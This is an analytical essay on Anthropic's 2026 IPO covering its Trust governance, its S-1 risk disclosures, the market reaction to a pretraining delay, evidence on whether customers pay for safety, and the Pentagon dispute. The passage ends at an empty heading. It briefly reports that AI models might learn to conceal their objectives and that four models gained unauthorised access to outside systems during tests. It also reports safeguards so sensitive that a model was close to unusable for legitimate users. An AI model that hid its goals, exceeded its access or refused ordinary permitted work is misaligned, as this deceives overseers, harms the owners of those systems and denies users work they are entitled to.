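People who bought shares at the IPO got Class A stock, which carries a full claim on profits but little control over the company. The Trust appoints four of the seven directors, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Class A holders can vote on the other three, but the founders' single Class F share would outvote all other stockholders combined.

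If the directors held back a profitable model for a year to finish testing it, shareholders who disagreed could not replace the board. They would also struggle to win a lawsuit, because the directors may weigh the public interest against profit. Anthropic gives whether to deploy a particular AI system as an example of such a decision. Axios had thought some investors might discount the stock for this reason, and it called the legal form a bigger deal than OpenAI's nonprofit foundation.

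Any such discount would be hard to isolate. Investors have long accepted founder control at other technology companies, including Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company. The Trust is much more unusual, but there is no version of Anthropic without it whose share price could be compared.

The seven founders can also dissolve the Trust if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders support them, NPR reported. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a dispute over delaying a model, the founders and employees could ally against the trustees. He expected the share price to react to safety decisions that hurt profits, which would give investors a reason to put pressure on the company. Staff would feel that pressure too, because they held an estimated $232 billion of Anthropic's shares after the IPO. This can somewhat reassure investors who worry that the Trust will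 cost them money, but it gives those who value the Trust as a guarantee of safety less reason to pay extra for the shares.

### What Anthropic warned investors about

*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that risk warnings fill about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages. They run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). The length alone is weak evidence of danger, because companies have a legal incentive to list every risk they can think of. Investors find it harder to sue over a danger that the company disclosed.

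Some of the warnings would apply to any company selling similar models. Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", that criminals could use its models for cyberattacks, and that models might learn to conceal their objectives. It said the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the cost of a catastrophic accident. It disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems during cybersecurity tests.

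A share price is a poor measure of the worst of these risks. An investor who expects a lawsuit or a ban to ruin Anthropic can protect her money by selling her shares, but selling will not help her if AI kills everyone, so that risk gives her no financial reason to pay less for them. Nolan noted that Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Even investors who agree with him could sensibly ignore that risk when deciding what to pay, and pay nothing extra for work that reduces it.

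According to Mills, Anthropic also warned in the filing that its success depends largely on developing the best models, which could conflict with its safety practices. A long delay to a new model would be especially expensive for Anthropic because it had committed to spend about $750 billion on computing. Some of those contracts require minimum payments regardless of how much computing its customers need.

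Speaking publicly about safety also creates political problems. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that its public positions and its executives' statements had drawn criticism from influential politicians. The company said it might face investigations, stricter enforcement than its rivals, and worse treatment over government contracts or staff visas, but it expected to continue its advocacy. It listed open disputes with the government, including the court case over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, a Federal Trade Commission inquiry, and the possible return of export controls.

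This political risk comes from being a safety-focused company, unlike the risk of a cyberattack. A rival could sell equally dangerous models, say little about the danger, and avoid most of the backlash. Even calling for the whole industry to slow down can get a company sued. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

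### Did Anthropic play down its willingness to pay for safety?

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the AI industry and worries about its dangers, thought Anthropic's S-1 filing made the company sound too much like a normal one. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) argued that Anthropic was "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety" and playing down the danger itself. As he read it, Anthropic would accept outside evaluators even if other companies did not, but would slow development only if the rest of the industry did too. He also wrote that Anthropic's core business plan was to use AI to build better AI, and that it expected to lose to its rivals if that plan failed.

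Mowshowitz (2026) had acknowledged a day earlier, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, that Anthropic sometimes does things he greatly appreciates, "including at substantial cost". Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission.

If Anthropic expected investors to pay more for a company that makes such sacrifices, it had a good reason to advertise them in the S-1. The muted account suggests that it expected investors to be indifferent at best. But legal caution could also explain the tone. A company that promises in a prospectus to put safety first can be sued if it breaks the promise, whereas Amodei's essay was not an offer to sell shares.

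### What buyers paid

Anthropic had expected to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, but it sold 980 million at $83 (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). The sale raised $81.3 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. NPR reported that Anthropic raised another $26 billion in a private placement, a sale of shares to selected investors.

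The initial price range implied a value of about $1.27 trillion to $1.41 trillion, which Anthropic easily exceeded. But two months earlier, The Irish Times had used a figure of $2 trillion in the headline *Will Anthropic's $2tn IPO make AI safer or more dangerous?* (2026), and the offer price valued the company at a quarter less.

The shortfall has ordinary explanations. Technology shares had been falling, and Anthropic's growth had slowed. Mowshowitz gives its third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, which was disappointing by the company's own standards. Before Anthropic's shares were listed, people were betting on the company's value in prediction markets, where it fell by about 4% on the news.

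IPO buyers paid about $22 for each dollar of annualised third-quarter revenue, which was about $67 billion. Private investors had paid about $21 in May, but that figure used the latest run-rate, while a quarterly total includes earlier months with lower sales. If revenue grew steadily through the quarter, the run-rate at the end of September was roughly $76 billion, and IPO buyers paid about $20 per dollar of sales. Relative to sales, the IPO and May prices are too close to suggest that public investors felt differently from private ones about the Trust, the mission or the 94 pages of warnings. But slower growth should have lowered the multiple and better profits should have raised it, so these changes could still hide a small premium or discount for safety.

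The price also depended on rapid growth. A value of $1.5 trillion fell within Rolfes's good case from June. In that case, Anthropic would have annual revenue of $400 billion to $500 billion by 2030 and would keep at least 55 cents of each dollar after the direct cost of providing its service. Investors who paid $1.5 trillion probably did not expect Anthropic to give up much growth for the sake of caution.

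Two investors who stayed away gave reasons that, as Krudy reported them, did not concern safety or the company's legal form. Will Hobbs, chief investment officer at the wealth manager Brooks Macdonald, told Newsweek that the valuation was too high given the doubts about the size of the market and Anthropic's ability to hold off competitors. Ken Fisher, a billionaire fund manager, said that a better time to buy a company's shares often comes long after its IPO.

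### The first seven days of trading

Anthropic's share price moved a lot before the company announced any delay. The values in this table assume about 18 billion shares, which is the $1.5 trillion valuation divided by the offer price.

| Time | Share price | Approximate value of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Offer price, November 18 | $83 | $1.5 trillion |
| First-day high, November 19 | about $115 | $2.1 trillion |
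| First-day close, November 19 | just over $97 | $1.75 trillion |
| Lowest trade in November | $73.85 | $1.3 trillion |
| Close, November 25 | about $82.80 | $1.5 trillion |
| Close, November 27 | $91.88 | $1.7 trillion |
| Close, November 30 | $106.45 | $1.9 trillion |

Anthropic was worth $1.75 trillion at the close of its first day of trading, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). For a few hours, its shares had been worth more than the $2 trillion reported in a September headline. Strong first days are common because banks usually set an IPO price low enough to be sure of selling all the shares. Investors bought eagerly even though, days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company.

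Anthropic's shares fell by more than 10% before trading opened on the second day, for reasons that had little to do with its safety commitments. *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (Dina, 2026) described a worldwide sell-off in which the Japanese investment company SoftBank lost 14.5%. Investors were worried about the chipmaker Nvidia, which had been supporting much of the AI industry and had just lost its chief executive. They also feared that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would make data centres harder to get approved. Apple was planning a competing AI agent, and Anthropic's banks were selling up to 147 million extra shares.

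The shares later fell to $73.85, 11% below the offer price, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026). They then recovered quickly. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026) reported a 10.98% gain on Friday, November 27. Calculated from Friday's close, the price at the end of Wednesday, the previous trading day, was about 20 cents below the offer price.

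### The delay of November 30

On Monday, November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay.

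Anthropic planned to use the time to better protect its models against theft and improve their alignment. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). The company would also try out a 14-day waiting period before using a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one.

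Nine days earlier, legal experts had told NPR that pressure from the stock market might discourage Anthropic from delaying risky models. The first such announcement after the IPO was a natural test of this concern. The shares opened about 7% higher and closed up $14.57, at $106.45. With about 18 billion shares outstanding, the rise added roughly $260 billion to the company's value.

### Measuring the reaction

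An event study estimates how much of a share's movement came from a piece of news. The analyst first works out how much the share would probably have moved anyway, given what the rest of the market did that day. The remainder is called the abnormal return:

AR = R − (β × M)

R is the share's return on the day, and M is the return on a market index. Beta, β, is the share's usual sensitivity to the market. A share with a beta of 2 tends to rise 2% when the market rises 1%. The full formula also subtracts the share's average daily drift, which is normally too small to matter over one day.

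Analysts usually estimate beta from months of past returns, which Anthropic did not have, so its beta has to be assumed. The Nasdaq Composite rose 1.45% on November 30, according to EconoTimes.

| Assumed beta | Expected rise | Abnormal return | Value of the abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.45% | 14.4% | about $239 billion |
| 2 | 2.90% | 13.0% | about $215 billion |

The choice of beta makes little difference, because the market's rise could explain all of Anthropic's gain only if Anthropic had a beta of almost 11, far higher than any large company's.

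The choice of index matters more. The Nasdaq Composite contains thousands of companies, many of which have little to do with AI, and several firms that supply AI data centres rose sharply that day. The storage company Seagate gained 10.6%, and Coherent, which makes optical equipment, gained 8.4%. The ten storage, chip and optical-equipment shares that EconoTimes listed rose by an average of 6.1%. Measured against them, Anthropic's abnormal return falls to about 9.8%. This probably understates the abnormal return, because a market report tends to pick out the biggest movers, but it suggests that some of the apparent response to Anthropic's news was enthusiasm for AI companies in general.

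### Could it have been chance?

Analysts judge whether an abnormal return is more than chance by comparing it with the share's usual daily swings. Anthropic had traded for only six days before November 30, which gives five daily returns because the first day had no previous closing price to compare with.

The shares lost about 15% over the four sessions after their debut, then gained 11% on the fifth. Even if they had fallen at a steady 3.9% a day, their typical daily move over the five sessions (the square root of the average squared return) would have been about 6%. The abnormal return on November 30 was 2.2 to 2.4 times as large. With only five earlier returns, the ratio would have to be about 2.6 to rule out chance by the usual statistical standard.

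This calculation is rough because it does not remove the market's own moves from the earlier returns and it assumes a steady decline. Removing the market's moves might make the typical swing somewhat smaller, but the real path was certainly bumpier, which would make the swing larger. The share gained 11% in one trading day before any announcement about a delay, so its 16% gain on the next trading day could plausibly have been unconnected with the delay.

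### What else happened that day

Even if the rise was not due to chance, the delay may not have caused it. Amodei's essay was already public when trading began, and the shares opened about 7% higher, then gained about another 8% by the close. Traders normally react to important news about a large company within minutes, so the later gain is harder to attribute to the essay. Some investors may have needed time to read and consider its more than 4,000 words, or they may have been reacting to something else.

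One possible explanation for Monday's rise is a rumour that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. Nolan reported that it had circulated in the AI industry over the weekend, though Anthropic had not confirmed it and some experts thought it overblown. MarketWatch also noted that the rise came ahead of an expected cybersecurity announcement. EconoTimes reported on the resulting papers only at 7:36 p.m. New York time, more than three hours after the market closed. Their results were modest, since established attacks were still faster at the key lengths now in use. So during trading hours, investors may have been betting on a much bigger result.

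Analysts' ratings are a weaker explanation. Rob Oliver of the investment bank Baird began covering the stock that week and advised clients to buy it, citing Anthropic's popularity with businesses and the rapid adoption of its new models. MarketWatch reported his advice on Tuesday, when the shares rose about another 3%, so it may have reached investors too late to explain Monday's gain. By then at least a dozen analysts rated the stock a buy, three were neutral and none recommended selling. The favourable ratings could have helped the shares on both Friday and Monday.

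As well as discussing the delay, Amodei's essay proposed laws that would require safety testing and place independent evaluators inside AI companies. He also wanted limits on how quickly companies could use AI to build more powerful AI. Such laws would bind Anthropic's rivals too, and large companies can often bear the cost of regulation more easily than small ones. An investor who thought the essay made these laws more likely could have bought the shares for that reason alone. MarketWatch's account of what preceded Monday's rise mentioned the proposed rules before it mentioned the delay.

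### How much the delay could have mattered

An event study can measure only the part of the news that surprised investors, and it is unclear how surprising the delay was. Investors who read the S-1 as Mowshowitz did would not have expected Anthropic to slow down alone. But on the first day of trading, Amodei had publicly promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that the company's systems were safe. In an interview that day, he compared Anthropic to a driver who could drive at 200 miles an hour but chose 90. Ygal Arounian, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, thought that investors already expected short delays, given Anthropic's record.

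The direct cost of a six-week delay is small. If it postponed every dollar that Anthropic will ever earn by six weeks, the company's value would fall by about 1.1%, or $18 billion, at a discount rate of 10%. The actual loss would be smaller, because customers would keep paying for existing models. The more serious danger is that rivals would catch up. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Arounian, however, did not expect "material impacts" on revenue unless the delay grew longer.

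The benefit to safety also looks small. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of AI development, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Investors probably did not add more than $200 billion to Anthropic's value for that benefit. They might have valued the delay as a sign of how carefully Anthropic would behave in future, but a delay that sacrifices so little is a weak signal.

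The rise counts against the idea that investors will always punish caution severely. If many shareholders had been ready to sell as soon as Anthropic put safety ahead of speed, a 15.9% gain on the day of the announcement would be surprising. The delay could still have had a smaller negative effect. If it had cut the share price by 3% while better news raised it by 19%, the overall gain would have been almost the same.

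Researchers usually deal with this problem by averaging the abnormal returns from dozens or hundreds of similar announcements, so that unrelated news tends to cancel out. That isn't possible with one company that has traded for only a few days. A second announcement from Anthropic would still be more informative than the first. By mid-January its shares will have traded for almost 40 days, long enough to estimate roughly their beta and normal swings. If Anthropic then extends the delay by several months, it will be making a sacrifice that Arounian, at least, expects to affect revenue.

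## Do customers choose an AI supplier for its safety?

Businesses often turn down an AI supplier that cannot protect their data or give reliable answers, so safety in that sense helps a company sell. There is almost no evidence that customers favour a supplier, or pay it more, because it works to prevent catastrophes. Anthropic's revenue has grown mainly with the release of better models. In the summer of 2026, one of its safety rules made its best publicly available model harder to sell to banks and hospitals, and the company changed the rule within three months.

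### What buyers mean by safety

A bank's security team and an AI safety researcher can mean different things when they ask whether a model is safe. The bank probably worries most about data protection: whether the supplier keeps its prompts, who can read them, and whether the supplier will train later models on them. It also wants reliability. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, picked out several warnings in Anthropic's S-1 that matter to ordinary office users, including invented answers, changing usage limits, and the retirement of models that customers have built their work around.

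Legal compliance overlaps with data protection, but a supplier can meet one requirement without meeting the other. For example, a law firm may trust a supplier to protect its data but still be unable to use the model, because professional rules limit who may see privileged documents.

A model's resistance to misuse can please or annoy customers. A company wants protection from an outsider who has stolen an employee's password, but it doesn't want the model to refuse the employee's legitimate questions. Some government buyers want fewer limits on use, as the Pentagon did.

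Customers have the least commercial reason to pay for the kind of safety Anthropic's founders cared about most, preventing catastrophe, because most of the benefit goes to people other than the customer. Preventing misuse can also conflict with data protection, because a supplier has to store and study its customers' activity to spot a slow, careful attack.

### How a large company picks a supplier

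A large company usually starts with a task, such as answering customers' emails, and a short list of suppliers. In *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) found that 65% of the large companies they surveyed preferred established suppliers where possible. The reasons were trust, easy integration with existing systems and simpler purchasing. This kind of trust helps Microsoft more than a young company with a strict safety policy.

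Security, legal and compliance staff then examine the suppliers, and they can usually veto one. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a big company taking on a new supplier that stores data has to notify its own customers, update contracts, and meet internal rules on storage and auditing. In *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, Willing (2026) lists questions that buyers should ask at this point, such as whether the supplier keeps logs as well as prompts, who holds the encryption keys, and which countries' authorities could access the data.

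Next the company tests the remaining models on its own work. AI Time Journal's *How to Choose an LLM Vendor in 2026* (2026) suggests scoring each supplier from 1 to 5 on six criteria. Capability gets 30% of the weight, price 20%, and data terms and reliability 15% each. The remaining 20% covers where the model can run and how the supplier retires old models. On this scale, a one-point lead in capability counts as much as a two-point lead in data terms. But if the security team has already excluded a supplier over its data terms, it stays excluded however capable its model is. These weights are one publication's advice, and buyers may use others.

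| Meaning of safety | What the buyer asks | Where it can decide the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection | Who can keep or read our data? | Security review, as a veto |
| Legal compliance | May we use the model for this work? | Legal review, as a veto |
| Resistance to misuse | Could an attacker exploit it, and will it refuse our staff? | Security review and trial |
| Reliability | Is it right often enough on our tasks? | Trial and contract renewal |
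| Prevention of catastrophe | Could it do great harm to outsiders? | Usually nowhere |

A company's choice of AI supplier is seldom final. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, 81% of companies were using or testing at least three model families. Once several suppliers have passed the security review, a company can easily move work to whichever has the best or cheapest model that month.

### What buyers tell surveyors

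Security and privacy rank at or near the top of the reasons business buyers give in surveys for their choice of AI. Menlo Ventures, a venture firm that has invested in Anthropic, asked organisations why they moved to a new language model (quoted in Willison, 2024). Futurum Group, a research firm, asked 876 decision-makers how they select AI suppliers. Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI* lists the major reasons given by companies that had changed their AI setup in the past year.

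| Question | Quality or expertise | Security, privacy or safety | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why move to a new model? (2024) | 42% | 46% | 44% |
| How do you select a supplier? (876 decision-makers) | 52% | 51% | 45% |
| Why did you change your setup? (largest companies) | 49% | 48% | 22% |
| Why did you change your setup? (less large companies) | 65% | 65% | 28% |

The order of the first two columns means little, because a one-point gap among 876 respondents is well within sampling error and people could give more than one reason. The answers also mix different kinds of safety. Morning Consult's wording, "Security, privacy or data governance", describes protection for the buyer's own business. Menlo's 2024 wording, "security and safety considerations", could cover anything from a leaked password to a rogue AI.

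Companies gave a different impression when asked what they had done. Menlo Ventures (2025) surveyed 150 technical decision-makers at large companies and start-ups in summer 2025. Over the previous year, 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier, 23% had not changed models, and 11% had switched suppliers. Menlo concluded that performance drove these decisions, and that buyers chose the best models over cheaper and faster ones.

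Menlo's stake in Anthropic gives it a reason to make the company look good, and its survey put Anthropic first, with 32% of business use to OpenAI's 25%. Wang and her co-authors work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture firm that has invested in OpenAI. Their survey of 100 senior executives at large companies around the world put OpenAI well ahead, with 78% of companies using its models compared with 44% for Anthropic's. The surveys used different measures. Menlo estimated each supplier's share of the work that companies gave to AI, while Wang and colleagues counted the companies using each supplier at all.

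Despite their opposing interests, the two firms largely agree on why Anthropic grew. Menlo Ventures dated its rise to the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and credited later gains largely to coding. Wang and her co-authors found that 75% of Anthropic's customers were using Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5, then its most advanced models, and that executives consistently cited rapid improvements in software development and data analysis. They also found rising trust in the leading AI companies, but this included OpenAI as well as Anthropic. Neither sample perfectly represents the whole market. Andreessen Horowitz's respondents, for instance, came from a private database and may be unusually advanced users of AI.

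### What people will pay for

Experiments can estimate how much people would pay for a safety feature by making them give something up for it. For *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. Each respondent chose six times between two invented subscription plans, with the option to refuse both. The plans varied in price, whether humans might review conversations, whether the company would train its models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content.

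Because Zou varied these features independently, she could separate their effects. The value of a feature is its effect on people's choices divided by the effect of a one-dollar change in price:

value of a feature = effect of the feature ÷ effect of $1

A promise of no human review made people about 11.6 percentage points more likely to choose a plan, while each extra dollar a month lowered that likelihood by about one point. Zou therefore estimates that the promise was worth $11.20 a month to them, compared with $6.46 for avoiding sponsored answers and $2.97 for keeping conversations out of training. For highly sensitive tasks, the value of avoiding human review rose to $15.24.

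These users would pay for privacy, but human review can also help catch people who misuse a model. When it serves that purpose, these users would be paying to avoid a safety measure.

In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), participants bid for a label guaranteeing that their data would not leak. The average bid was close to the theoretical optimum, so participants were willing to pay roughly the full economic cost of a leak. Those who chose personalised AI bid more than the theory predicted. But real suppliers can rarely guarantee against leaks, and people would probably pay less for a weaker promise.

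Customers' reported purchases are less encouraging than the results of either experiment. More than 80% of Zou's respondents were concerned about how companies use their conversations, yet only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. This may be partly because about 60% did not know whether their assistant's maker trained on their conversations. Zou found that knowing the policy predicted protective behaviour better than concern did.

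Her results on trust also weigh against the idea that a reputation for safety attracts the public. Among people who ranked both, 59% trusted Claude more than ChatGPT, but Claude was the main assistant of only 7% of users, compared with 58% for ChatGPT. Only 41% of people who knew of Claude but didn't use it put it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76% of its users. Non-users trusted both ChatGPT and Gemini more than Claude. Using Claude may create trust, or people who already trust it may be more likely to choose it, and Zou could not tell which from a single survey.

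Neither experiment tested how much anyone would pay for a model less likely to cause a disaster. Both also studied individuals, whereas Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, which have lawyers, regulators and far more data to lose.

### Anthropic's sales and its newest models

Anthropic has long argued that businesses want the reliability that its safety work produces. In its S-1, Rijo reported, the company said it thinks businesses choose Claude partly because it is built to follow written rules about safety and honesty. It also cited cost, saying that Claude Opus 5.5 had cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. A company's own account of its appeal is weak evidence, and its customers' behaviour is a better test.

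The company's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45% from the second quarter, which implies about $11.6 billion in the second quarter and $4.7 billion in the first. Customers have tended to move quickly to Anthropic's newest models. Menlo Ventures reported that within a month of Claude 4's release in May 2025, 45% of Anthropic's users had adopted Claude Sonnet 4, and the share using the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet had fallen from 83% to 16%.

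Customers moved quickly to Anthropic's newer models, which suggests that they were mainly buying capability. Customers who cared only about Anthropic's safety policies would have had little reason to move so quickly, because the same company stood behind the older models. But the figures cover only choices between Anthropic's models, and a customer could have picked the company for its safety and then upgraded. A newer model may also be more reliable as well as more capable.

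The timing of Anthropic's growth also suggests that customers chose it for capability. Ramp, a payments company, found that less than 8% of American businesses were paying Anthropic in April 2025, compared with roughly 32% for OpenAI, according to VentureBeat. By February 2026 Anthropic was winning about 70% of its contests with OpenAI among businesses buying AI for the first time. Anthropic had presented itself as the careful company since 2021, so that reputation cannot by itself explain such a sudden rise. The reputation may have mattered more as businesses gave AI more important work, but the models also improved greatly over the same period. Axios credited Anthropic's lead largely to its early focus on business customers.

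Safety could still be a requirement that suppliers must meet before customers will consider them. Suppose 100 banks refuse to deal with any supplier that keeps their data. Two suppliers agree to delete it and a third does not. If surveyed later, all 100 banks could truthfully say they chose their supplier because it had the better model, even though the third supplier lost every sale because it would not delete the data. Sales figures and surveys of existing customers tend not to reveal a requirement that every successful supplier has already met.

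### Safety measures that put customers off

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in early June 2026 as the public version of Mythos 5, with extra safeguards. Software screened every prompt before it reached the model. If the software flagged one, the user got either a refusal or an answer from the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, this screening prevented several independent organisations from fully testing Fable 5. Gizmodo reported that within hours of the release, some early users said the safeguards were so sensitive that the model was close to unusable.

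Anthropic loosened the safeguards three months later. Users of Fable 5.1 would see 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Interventions frustrate legitimate customers, who choose an expensive model and get a cheaper one's answer. Anthropic therefore had a commercial reason to cut false alarms, whether or not it thought the old settings were too strict.

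Restricting a release gives up sales more directly. Anthropic still offers some models, including Mythos 5, only to approved partners, and outsiders can't easily estimate what a general release would have earned. The Trump administration kept Fable 5 off the market for part of June on national security grounds. Hammond (2026), in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, reported that this hurt Anthropic's revenue that month. Because the government made that decision, the lost sales are weak evidence of how customers respond to a company's own caution.

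The data retention rule was a better test. Anthropic began keeping all prompts and answers from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days. An attacker can split a cyberattack into innocent-looking requests across several accounts, and a supplier that deletes each request immediately cannot connect them. Many businesses had been using AI under a promise of zero data retention, and the new rule removed that option for these two models. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, blocked requests to Fable 5 from any customer that had not agreed to share data.

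In an August risk report, Anthropic wrote that the rule would be unpopular and "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Competitors did not follow, and the same month OpenAI began testing a system meant to detect patterns of misuse without giving its staff access to customers' prompts. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* reported that Aaron Levie, chief executive of the cloud storage company Box, predicted Anthropic would change course because "they'll see it in the revenue".

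In its risk report, Anthropic described the retention rule as its own decision and explained why it accepted the drawbacks. This is stronger evidence than Hammond's article, which attributes the rule to the Trump administration. Some independent testers were also withholding prompts because of the rule before Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June, so the rule did not originate in the terms of the July relaunch. The rule would be a poor test of Anthropic's own caution if the administration had imposed it.

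At the start of September, Anthropic announced a replacement. Customers will keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Automated systems will search the data for signs of serious misuse and send any warnings to the customer, without Anthropic's staff needing to look at it. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable with no data retention. This arrangement suits a bank whose password has been stolen, since the bank wants to catch the thief. It may work less well if the customer's own managers are misusing the model, because they could ignore the warning.

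### Did customers leave?

Ramp's records of company spending show no general departure of customers from Anthropic. The table gives the share of American businesses in Ramp's data that paid Anthropic anything. The September figure is calculated from October's rise.

| Month in 2026 | Businesses paying Anthropic | Events |
|---|---|---|
| May | 41% | Before Fable 5 |
| June | 42.4% | Fable 5 released with 30-day retention, then withdrawn |
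| July | 43.5% | Fable 5 relaunched |
| August | 43.8% | OpenAI previews its alternative |
| September | about 43.7% | Anthropic drops the retention requirement |
| October | 44.8% | First full month after the change |

Anthropic's growth stalled in August and September and resumed in October, as one would expect if the rule had been holding it back. But the changes are small, and Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* noted that business adoption of AI as a whole slowed in August. A month after the rule changed, Anthropic was also growing its sales to customers more slowly than OpenAI, although it was gaining customers faster. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, found that spending on processing text rose only 0.5% for Anthropic in October, compared with 2.1% for OpenAI.

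The data on Fable 5 itself look worse. A month after the relaunch, it made up 11.4% of businesses' spending on Anthropic's models, while OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, made up 23% of spending on OpenAI's, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. Ramp blamed the price, which was about twice Sol's. Investors and analysts also told Hammond that price was the main reason, and that older models could do most of what businesses needed. In *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*, Kitson (2026) reports that Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, blamed the data rules as well as the cost.

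The effects of price and the data-retention rule are hard to separate. Businesses were soon spending more on Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic launched in late July, than on Fable 5. Opus 5 was cheaper, but it was also exempt from the retention rule, which applied only to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. When Anthropic launched Fable 5.1, it relaxed the data rule, reduced refusals and made it 75% cheaper to reuse information the model had already processed. Any recovery in sales could have come from any of these changes.

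Mowshowitz listed data retention among the causes of Anthropic's weak third quarter, along with several unpopular versions of Opus and a strong new OpenAI model. Anthropic was also disclosing that its models had broken into outside systems during tests, which may have worried some buyers.

Some businesses were meanwhile moving towards models that their makers cannot monitor at all. Fortune (2026) reported that 6.1% of Ramp's business customers that buy AI were paying for platforms that offer open-source and Chinese models in July, up from 4.5% in January. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so a business can keep its data to itself. Fortune attributed the models' appeal to lower prices, more control and better assurance about data. A business that switches may gain data protection but lose the supplier's checks for misuse.

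Ramp's data would also miss many of the customers most likely to object to retention. Its sample of more than 70,000 American organisations leans towards technology companies and leaves out large corporations that use other expense systems. Ramp also counts a business as Anthropic's customer if it pays for any of Anthropic's models, so a bank that rejected Fable 5 but kept using Opus would not appear as a loss.

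The clearest evidence of lost sales comes from those larger and more regulated companies. Willing reported that financial institutions, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the new models, and that Microsoft had restricted its own staff's use of them. Anthropic admitted that many customers in regulated industries had found it difficult to use models with retention. It worked on the replacement with more than 100 companies, consulted all of the largest US banks, and offers the result for free. It probably would not have done so in response to only a few complaints. It had also found that customers who understood the reason for a safeguard could still refuse to buy a model that came with it.

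## What did Anthropic lose and gain by refusing the Pentagon's terms?

Anthropic gave way on data retention within three months. Earlier in 2026, it had kept two limits on military use of Claude even after the US government threatened to cut it off from federal business. The refusal cost Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million, other government work and an unknown number of private sales. The refusal also sent Claude to the top of the app stores. The measured losses are small compared with Anthropic's revenue, and there is little sign that the rise in popularity lasted.

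### The two limits

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave them looser terms than it gave commercial customers, allowing offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model, however, and had no technical means of blocking a prohibited use.

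In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

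The Pentagon held that it, not a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic had suggested in December that officials could call for permission when they needed an exception. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* that Michael was also outraged by Amodei's answer to a hypothetical question about using Claude to stop missiles heading for the United States. A commander who needs an answer in minutes has good reason to distrust a system that depends on a supplier's consent.

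### From negotiation to blacklist

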